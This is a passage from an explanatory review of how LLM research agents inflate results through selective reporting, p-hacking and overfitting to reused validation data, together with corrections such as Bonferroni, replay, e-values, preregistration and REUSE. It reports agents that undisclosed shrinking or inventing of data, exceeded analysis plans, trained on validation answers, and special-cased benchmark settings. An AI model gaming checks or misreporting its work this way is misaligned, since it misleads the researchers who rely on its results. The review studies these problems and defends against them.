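| Agent Laboratory chose the best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst on training and validation data | 0% | 49.0% |

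Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data. The problem was that the selection step had access to the test scores. A developer could fix this by hiding the scores until the system has made its selection.

The experiment shows what drives the choice but doesn't measure how much the choice inflates the reported results. The inflation depends partly on the size of the test set. If five equally good programs each have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent, the best score on 10,000 test examples will exceed 80% by about half a percentage point on average. On 100 examples, it will exceed 80% by nearly 5 points. Both systems sometimes used a small part of the data, or made up their own data, without disclosing this in the paper.

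Complete records make selective reporting easier to detect. Luo and colleagues used an LLM to look for it in a set of projects, half of which had reported results selectively. The LLM's accuracy was 53.5%, little better than guessing, when it was given only the paper, and 70% when it was also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it missed a third of the projects with selective reporting and wrongly flagged 27% of the others.

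### Dividing the threshold by the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction is a simple safeguard against false positives from repeated testing. If a loop will run T tests, it accepts a result only if the p-value is below α/T, where α is the acceptable overall false-positive rate. Each test then has at most an α/T chance of passing a false hypothesis, so the chance that any of them does is at most α.

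In the first example, dividing an α of 0.05 by 20 tries gives a threshold of 0.0025. This stricter threshold reduces the power of a typical test from 80% to about 41%. A hypothesis that passes is then true 62% of the time instead of 14%, and only 12% of runs produce a pass, down from 69%.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system in which one LLM agent proposes a hypothesis about a data set, such as "longer counterarguments are more persuasive". Another agent tests it and returns the p-value, the effect size and advice for refining the hypothesis. The first agent might then propose testing whether citations explain the effect of length. After up to T such steps, ExperiGen corrects for the repeated tests by accepting only hypotheses with p below α/T.

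This may not be enough, because the agent refines each hypothesis after seeing results from the same data. Suppose that water has no effect in the greenhouse and the loop has two steps, so the threshold is 0.025. The first hypothesis, that water raises yield overall, fails. But the output also lists the effect in each of 20 rows, and the model writes a new hypothesis about the row with the largest effect. If the rows are independent, the chance that this row passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, instead of the intended 2.5%. The threshold accounts for the two tests but not for the search through 20 rows to choose the second one.

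A valid correction has to count both the hypotheses the loop wrote and those it could have written if earlier results had been different. Agents that correct their own p-values have the same problem. Gunsilius and colleagues found that their corrections did not restore the nominal error rate, because the agents had also chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

The risk of a false positive also depends on the kind of refinement. Checking whether citations explain the effect of length can remove a false positive because it makes the original claim harder to support, but restricting a claim to the group where it looks strongest, as in the greenhouse example, can create one.

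Dividing by T also doesn't account for ExperiGen's outer loop, which restarts the process with up to N new hypotheses. If 20 starting hypotheses are all false and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Dividing by N × T would account for the extra starts but not for hypotheses shaped by earlier results. Sengupta and colleagues instruct the testing agent to apply a further correction to families of related hypotheses, which may help if the agent identifies those families properly.

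Other evidence for ExperiGen doesn't depend on the α/T rule. Data scientists reviewed hypotheses by hand and judged fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's to be false discoveries, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. Such a review can catch confounders and bad reasoning, but a chance pattern can look convincing to an expert. A stronger check was an experiment with a large consumer brand, in which a hypothesis about what makes people fill in a form led to a significant effect on new data (p < 10⁻⁶). This result doesn't validate ExperiGen's other hypotheses.

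### Replaying the agent's choices

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require a list of everything an agent might have tried. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and measure how much its choice of analysis depends on the result:

1. The original agent chooses an analysis and reports its p-value.
2. A program runs that analysis on many smaller samples of the data. It sorts them into favourable samples, where the p-value is at least as low as the original one, and unfavourable samples.
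3. Fresh copies of the agent receive samples from both groups and choose their own analyses.
4. The researchers count how often the copies choose the original analysis in each group.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value needs no correction. Suppose instead that the original p-value is 0.02, and the copies choose the same analysis for 60% of favourable samples and 20% of unfavourable ones. If there is no real effect, 2% of data sets should be favourable. The corrected p-value is the share of the agent's choices of this analysis that should come from those data sets:

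(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.058

The result was significant at the 5% level before the correction and isn't afterwards. In simulations, the method brought false-positive rates close to 5%.

Replaying the agent to calculate a correction can take many runs, and one of the set-ups used 240 for every corrected result. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that its choices depend on the results in much the same way in small samples as in the full data. If the request is so open that the agent rarely chooses the same analysis twice, there may be too few matches to calculate a correction. A person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results introduces another kind of selection, which replaying the agent can't measure.

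### Evidence that builds up across tests

A Bonferroni correction requires the loop to fix the number of tests in advance. POPPER, the framework in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025), tests different implications of one main hypothesis and combines the results using e-values, which allow it to decide after each test whether to run another.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. It works like the payout on a fair 1-unit bet against "no effect". A bettor who starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each test has a running total equal to the product of the e-values. If there is no effect, the chance that this total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The loop can therefore stop when the total reaches 20 and keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%, however many tests it runs.

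One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is to calculate 1/(2√p):

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 39.1 |

A loop that accepted the first p-value below 0.05 would have stopped after one test. This loop has to continue, and the weak result from the second test stays in the record and reduces the total.

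The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the data the loop has already used. If the loop uses one result to choose the most promising row of the greenhouse and then tests that row on the same plants, the new p-value is too low, which makes the e-value too high. E-values solve the problem of deciding when to stop, but they don't correct for reusing data.

The 5% limit also covers only one main hypothesis. A loop that moves on to another after each failure adds up to a 5% chance of a false pass each time. To keep the overall rate below 5% across 20 main hypotheses, the loop would need a total of 400 for each one instead of 20, again provided that the data did not shape the later hypotheses.

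### Committing to a test in advance

To preregister a study, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust either one to fit the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this protection depends on the data not existing yet. If the data already exist, an agent can analyse them many times before it files its plan.

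Their own work concerns studies that use an LLM to label data, where a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the labels show the desired effect. They propose preregistering the prompt and analysis, then running them on the next suitable LLM released, which nobody could have used to tune the prompt.

They tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, an LLM estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when the true number was presumably zero. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. Some combinations of prompt and settings produced a false effect with one LLM, but about 73% of these did not produce one with the next LLM released. They then preregistered their own experiment, in which six of seven combinations that had produced a false effect with the previous LLM did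 not produce one with the first eligible new LLM.

The false effects that carried over to the next LLM probably came from errors that several LLMs share.

A hypothesis loop can explore freely and then preregister its final hypothesis for a single test on new data. In the first example, a hypothesis that passes has a 14% chance of being true. If it also passes an independent test with the same error rates, the odds that it is true rise from 16:99 to 256:99, a 72% chance. If 30% of proposals are true, a hypothesis that passes both tests has a 99% chance of being true. However, only 64% of true hypotheses pass both. The gain disappears if the new test repeats the old one's fixed error, as it would if the grower kept the same fertiliser on the sunniest bench.

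The plan should include the rule for reaching a verdict, since this is what Claude Code most often left out when told to favour a hypothesis. Software or a person also has to enforce the plan, because even with the ordinary prompt, Claude Code exceeded its plan in all 20 runs and ran about 2.6 times as many analyses as it had planned.

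## Overfitting to data that the loop reuses

A loop can't always collect new data for each test. For example, loops that write prediction programs often score hundreds of versions on the same validation data. Each version is in effect a hypothesis that its method predicts better than the previous one. Some of the apparent improvement may come from chance features of the validation data, and that part will disappear on held-out data.

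### Choosing the best of 50 equal models

Suppose a loop trains 50 models to predict whether a tomato plant will give an above-average crop, and scores each on the same 500 plants. The models' errors are independent, and none has learned anything useful, so each has a true accuracy of 50%.

By chance, a single model's score varies with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value of 50%, so the top-scoring model gets about 55% and looks 5 points better than it is.

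The table shows how many points the best score is too high, on average, for other numbers of models and cases:

| Validation cases | Best of 5 models | Best of 50 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Trying 1,000 models instead of 50 raises the exaggeration in the best score by less than half, and using 100 times as many cases cuts it to a tenth. Real models also tend to share many mistakes, especially when each is a small change to the last, so their scores rise and fall together and the best score is less exaggerated.

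### When later choices depend on earlier scores

This calculation assumes the loop trained all 50 models without using any scores. A loop that uses earlier scores to build its next model can overfit much more.

Suppose the loop learns only whether each model scored above or below 50%. It reverses the answers of every model that scored below, since a model that is right 48% of the time on a yes-or-no question becomes right 52% of the time when reversed. Then it has all the models vote. Each model is now about 1.8 points better than chance on those 500 plants, and the vote combines these small advantages:

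| Models | Score of the best single model | Score of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 55% | 60% |
| 200 | 56% | 69% |
| 500 | 57% | 79% |

On new plants, the vote would still be right only half the time.

The loop got one bit of information about each model, a yes or a no. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves more generally that the exaggeration can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of bits divided by the number of cases. The proof assumes that programs can behave differently depending on the case.

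Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed ways to answer a series of questions from one data set when each question may depend on earlier answers. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) explain in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that results in this field guarantee that conclusions will hold on new data if the answers reveal only limited information about the old data. Also in 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied the idea to machine-learning competitions, where entrants can adjust their models after seeing each score on a public leaderboard. Their method, the Ladder, releases a new, rounded score only when an entry clearly beats the best one so far.

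### Molecular predictions on held-out data

In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a loop's improvement remained on held-out data. They gave LLM agents 36 prediction tasks, each about one molecular property, such as solubility or how quickly the liver clears a molecule. The agents started from a strong program and could change how it described molecules, edit the model code or add outside data, but could make only one of these kinds of change at a time. Before each trial, software restored all files unrelated to that kind of change, so the researchers could attribute any gain to it.

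Ning and colleagues allowed about 100 trials for each kind of change on the largest group of tasks and about 30 on the other two. They then retrained the version with the best average validation score and scored it once on held-out molecules. The table shows the average gain over the starting program, first on validation data and then on held-out data. A gain of 0.041 is a 4.1% improvement on the starting score.

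| Group of tasks | Molecule descriptions | Model code | Outside data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TDC (22 tasks) | 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.041 → 0.003 | 0.032 → 0.013 |
| MoleculeNet (10 tasks) | 0.020 → 0.010 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 0.001 → 0.001 |
| Polaris (4 tasks) | 0.028 → −0.014 | 0.066 → 0.042 | 0.022 → −0.019 |

On TDC, changes to the model code produced the largest validation gain but almost no held-out gain. Ning and colleagues consider this consistent with selection on noise, since the loop chose the best of 100 trials using small validation sets. Judging from the training set sizes, each task had roughly 80 to 2,100 validation molecules.

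But selection on noise should widen the gap as trials accumulate, and this gap did not grow. Between the earliest and last versions that the researchers re-examined, the validation gain rose from 0.021 to 0.035 and the held-out gain rose from −0.014 to 0.002, so the initial gap of 0.035 barely changed. The later changes may therefore have been real improvements to a poor starting version. Part of the gap could also come from differences between the validation and held-out molecules, which the benchmark separates by chemical structure.

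The loss from adding outside data on Polaris probably has a different cause. Ning and colleagues suggest distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a loop learns from and the data it is later applied to. The added measurements came from laboratory tests that did not match the benchmark's. In the greenhouse, this would be like adding records from another tomato variety. A larger validation set reduces selection noise but doesn't correct a mismatch between the added data and the final test. With only four tasks, some of the fall from 0.022 to −0.019 could also be chance.

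Other gains survived. On Polaris, changes to the model code kept 0.042 of their 0.066 gain, while a standard automated search over model settings gained at most 0.010 with the same number of trials. One of the agents' changes averaged predictions from several training runs, which reduces random error. On TDC, outside data raised the held-out score by 0.17 for predicting which molecules the enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down and by 0.08 for predicting how long drugs stay in the body.

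Agents that search for outside data can also accidentally bring in test data, because public databases often copy one another. Ning and colleagues used a filter that compared the structures of new molecules with those of the held-out molecules, without reading the held-out answers. It rejected three files that contained 64–89% of a task's held-out molecules. The Polaris data passed this filter and still made predictions worse, so screening for copied molecules did not ensure that new data would help.

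### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Despite the theoretical danger, researchers have reused some machine-learning benchmarks for years with little sign of overfitting. Bertran and colleagues propose that this is because successful strategies are simple to describe. A strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about the particular cases in the validation data.

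They tested this on eight data sets covering tasks such as image classification and language modelling, using Claude Opus in three roles:

1. An explorer tries up to several hundred versions of a training program. It sees the validation score of each version but not the validation cases.
2. A compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy in at most 32 tokens. One longer prompt named a type of image network, the size of each layer and the training settings.
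3. A reproducer, starting fresh, receives only this prompt and the training data. It writes and trains its own model.

The researchers repeated the last two steps each time the explorer set a new best score. The reproducer matched the explorer in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first version, so the 32 tokens contained useful information.

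A score counted as a match if it came within 5% of the explorer's. An accuracy of 90% would therefore match one of 94%, so the comparison could miss overfitting of a few points. The explorer's own results are stronger evidence against overfitting, because its validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight data sets.

The researchers then tested their one-bit version of the Ladder, in which the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. On every data set, its held-out results were as good as or slightly better than those with full scores. For these tasks, the agents seem to have needed to know little more than whether each change helped.

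All this assumes that Claude had not memorized the validation data during its own training. Several of the data sets are public and well known, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully rule out memorization.

### The description-length bound

A mathematical bound links short descriptions to limited overfitting. If the validation data can influence the final model only through one of M possible messages, at most M models can result, and in principle someone could list them all before looking at the validation data.

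For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Multiplying this by M covers every model on the list. Setting the result equal to an acceptable error rate δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

Because M is inside a logarithm, even a very long list widens the margin only moderately.

Bertran and colleagues applied the bound to the one-bit Ladder with 5,000 validation cases, at most 50 versions and at most seven improvements. They divided an overall error rate of 5% equally among the seven improvements, so δ is 0.05/7. The first version always counts as an improvement, so it has only one possible history, and the margin is 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, the six after the first could have come at any of the 49 later versions, which gives about 14 million possible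 histories, but the margin only about doubles, to 4.7 points.

A sharper formula for classification tasks gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The measured differences between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points and stayed within these margins.

The bound is much weaker for the 32-token prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, it allows an error of about 19 points, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. It also applies only to the reproducer's model. The prompt experiment therefore supports the idea that good strategies are simple, but it doesn't guarantee the explorer's scores.

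### Agents with access to the validation cases

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by telling the explorers to maximize validation accuracy at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the explorers set a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

This can't be attributed to the instruction alone, because no experiment changed only the instruction. The researchers also let the agents read the validation cases and their answers, and the agents learned to train on them. Several tasks had smaller validation sets (200 images instead of 5,000 in one task), and two had deliberately wrong labels.

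The advantage disappeared when a reproducer worked from a 128-token prompt without the validation data. Checking whether the score could be reproduced caught all 38 overfitted results and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. Reproduction is therefore a useful check on an agent whose methods are hard to inspect, though it requires training another model for every result. It might miss subtler overfitting, since most of these agents had trained on the answers.

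### Unreliable scoring in long searches

Some AI research agents get worse when they search for longer, and earlier work attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, argue that the main cause was inconsistent scoring. They tested an agent on 30 Kaggle machine-learning competitions and ranked it against the human entrants on a scale where 100 is best.

When the agent split the data and reported its own scores, its average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. A version could score well because of an easy split or incorrect scoring code. In one case, a bug gave perfect validation scores on any split, which ruined the rest of the search.

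The researchers then fixed the data split in advance, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final entry. They also hid the answers and had separate software do the scoring. The agent's rank rose to 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Choosing the final entry with the search data worked almost as well as choosing it with the saved 10%, which would be unlikely if the agent had seriously overfitted to the search data.

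The new procedure changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of easy splits, bugs and agents that manipulated their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting could still appear with more computation.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how much an agent loses by choosing the wrong final entry. They compared the entry with the best validation score the agent reported to the entry that did best on the hidden test. When the agent made independent attempts for 24 hours, its chosen entry ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best one. In a single 24-hour session, the gap was 1.9 points. They suggest the gap is smaller because a single session keeps using the same scoring code, which makes its scores easier to compare.

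Running three sessions in parallel raised the rank of the best available entry from 69.3 to 71.8, but raised the rank of the chosen entry only from 66.5 to 67.8. These differences could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if extra candidates help only to the extent that the loop can identify the best one. Some gap between the best and chosen entries is unavoidable, because the best entry on the hidden test scored highest partly by luck.

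### Forecasts tested on later years

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had an agent search for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent could edit one program, and a fixed evaluator measured that program's forecasting error on 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total. Shin added the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended, then scored each final program on that data once.

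The table gives each program's typical error as a share of the error from a simple average of the forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements:

| Search | 2000–2016, used in the search | 2017–2025, held out | Held out, without 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

On the later data, Runs 1 and 2 still beat both the simple average and the best methods from the study that Shin set out to improve. Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Its search score was better than Run 1's, so no one could have identified it as the failure from the search scores.

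The later period has only 36 quarters, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The economy also changed during the pandemic, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from selection noise and how much from distribution shift. The LLM may also have learned about 2017–2025 in training, even though the data were not in its files.

The agent also departed from its instructions. Shin had asked it to improve one method without combining it with others, but the experiment log shows that all three searches drifted from this as gains became harder to find. Run 3, which failed, stayed closest to the original method.

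### Programs that recognize the benchmark

Gallego's experiments show overfitting that has little to do with random noise. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for graphics processors and tried to make them run faster. After each round, the loop kept the new program if it scored better on a few settings, such as particular data sizes. A final test used a setting the loop had never measured.

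Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 failed to bring a similar improvement on the new one. Gallego examined each failure:

- Nine programs were tuned to the measured settings, usually with a special fast route for them. Gallego calls this fingerprinting. One such program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but at only 0.90 times its speed on the new one.
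- Two gave wrong answers in the new setting.
- Three used a general strategy that suited only the measured data.
- Two were real improvements that had no room to show, because the original program was already close to the hardware's limit in the new setting.

Rewarding the models for speed on a few settings was enough to make them exploit the benchmark, even though nobody had told them to and the task descriptions specified programs that worked in general.

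The 16 failures also understate the problem. Three task descriptions had revealed the final setting by mistake, and four programs passed because they included a special route for it. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the searches, the resulting programs had no such routes.

### Why the studies disagree

The amount of validation data explains some of the differences. In Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs, each score came from thousands of cases. Ning and colleagues' smallest task had fewer than 100 validation molecules, and Shin's agent had 65 quarters of data. Gallego's loop measured only a few settings, so a program could treat each one separately. Repeating the measurements would have made the measured speeds more precise but would not have shown how the programs performed in other settings.

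The risk of overfitting depends on how many candidates the loop tries relative to the amount of data, and on what those candidates can do. Shin's searches tried about three programs for every quarter in the data, while the one-bit Ladder allowed one model for every 100 validation cases. A program that can identify its test setting also has many ways to exploit particular cases, whereas a standard training recipe has few.

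Access to the validation answers had the clearest effect. Agents that could read the answers trained on them, while agents that saw only scores had to use those scores to find patterns in the validation data. Hiding the answers and scoring each version with separate software would prevent agents from training on them.

The effect of instructions is harder to assess. Bertran and colleagues' ordinary prompt told the agents to try a range of approaches, and their aggressive prompt came with access to the answers. Gallego's models exploited the benchmark without such encouragement. Prasad and colleagues' rule against shortcuts had only a small effect on average. Developers therefore can't rely on careful wording to prevent overfitting.

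### One final test

The simplest safeguard is to score the final version once on held-out data, as Ning and colleagues and Shin did. The loop can still search freely, but with less data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set aside 20% of the labelled data to guide the search and choose the final entry, separate from the competitions' own test data. A small held-out set also gives an imprecise score. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points with 500 cases and 1.4 with 5,000.

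The held-out test also works only once. If the final version fails and the loop uses that result to try again, the held-out data have become validation data, and the next version needs a new test. The held-out data must also differ from the validation data in the ways that matter. Gallego recommends changing something that the agent has no information about and can't cover by listing every possibility, such as the statistical pattern of the input.

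### Limiting the feedback

A loop can reuse data more safely if each test reveals less. The one-bit Ladder guarantees a margin for every improvement, but only if the researchers set the maximum numbers of versions and improvements before the search begins.

The drawback is that the loop learns less from a failure. This did not affect performance in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, but it could be serious when the details of a failure suggest the next hypothesis, as they did in the A-Lab's work on CaFe₂P₂O₉. One compromise is to give the loop detailed results from one dataset and only yes-or-no answers from another.

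### Budgeting for every possible history

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that combines this compromise with a statistical test. An LLM uses detailed results from development data to propose several changes to a system. The software then compares each proposal with the current system on a separate evaluation set, which it reuses in every round. The LLM's only feedback from this set is which proposal the software accepted, if any.

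For each proposal, the software takes the cases where only one of the two systems succeeds and counts how many of those successes belong to the proposal. If the proposal is no better, its share should be at most half on average. The software calculates a p-value from the count and accepts the proposal only if the p-value is small enough.

REUSE corrects for all the proposals that the LLM could have made if earlier decisions had been different, as well as those it did make. Suppose the LLM makes eight proposals per round, and the loop has accepted two in the first nine rounds. The two acceptances could have come in any of 36 pairs of rounds, with 8 × 8 choices of proposal, which gives 2,304 possible histories. Each history could be followed by eight new proposals, so the correction in round ten has to allow for 18,432 comparisons.

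REUSE divides an overall error rate among all such comparisons in all rounds. If the overall rate is 5%, the error rate allowed for each proposal is about 0.0016 in the first round and, after two acceptances, about 0.000000002 in round ten. If the evaluation set has 2,000 cases and the two systems differ on 200 of them, a proposal must look just over 2 percentage points better to pass in the first round and just over 4 points better to pass in round ten. Small improvements therefore become harder to accept as the search goes on.

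Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that predict the type of forest in an area. Each search lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, and they ran 30 searches with each method. They counted an accepted change as false if it brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 cases. The results with 2,000 evaluation cases were:

| Rule for accepting changes | Changes accepted per search | False changes in 30 searches | Final improvement |
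| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Error rate divided equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE probably did better than the equal division because it sets a looser standard in the early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. With 10,000 evaluation cases, the equal division almost caught up, at 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19.

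Accepting the best score in each round produced many false changes, but the final program was as good as the one from REUSE. Its score on the reused data was only 0.43 points too high. In this test, the main benefit of REUSE was that people could trust each accepted change. That matters more when every change is a scientific claim than when only the final program is important. The evidence comes from one data set and one small LLM.

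The guarantee also requires the evaluation cases to be a random sample of the cases that matter. REUSE therefore does not protect against distribution shift or a fixed error in the evaluator.
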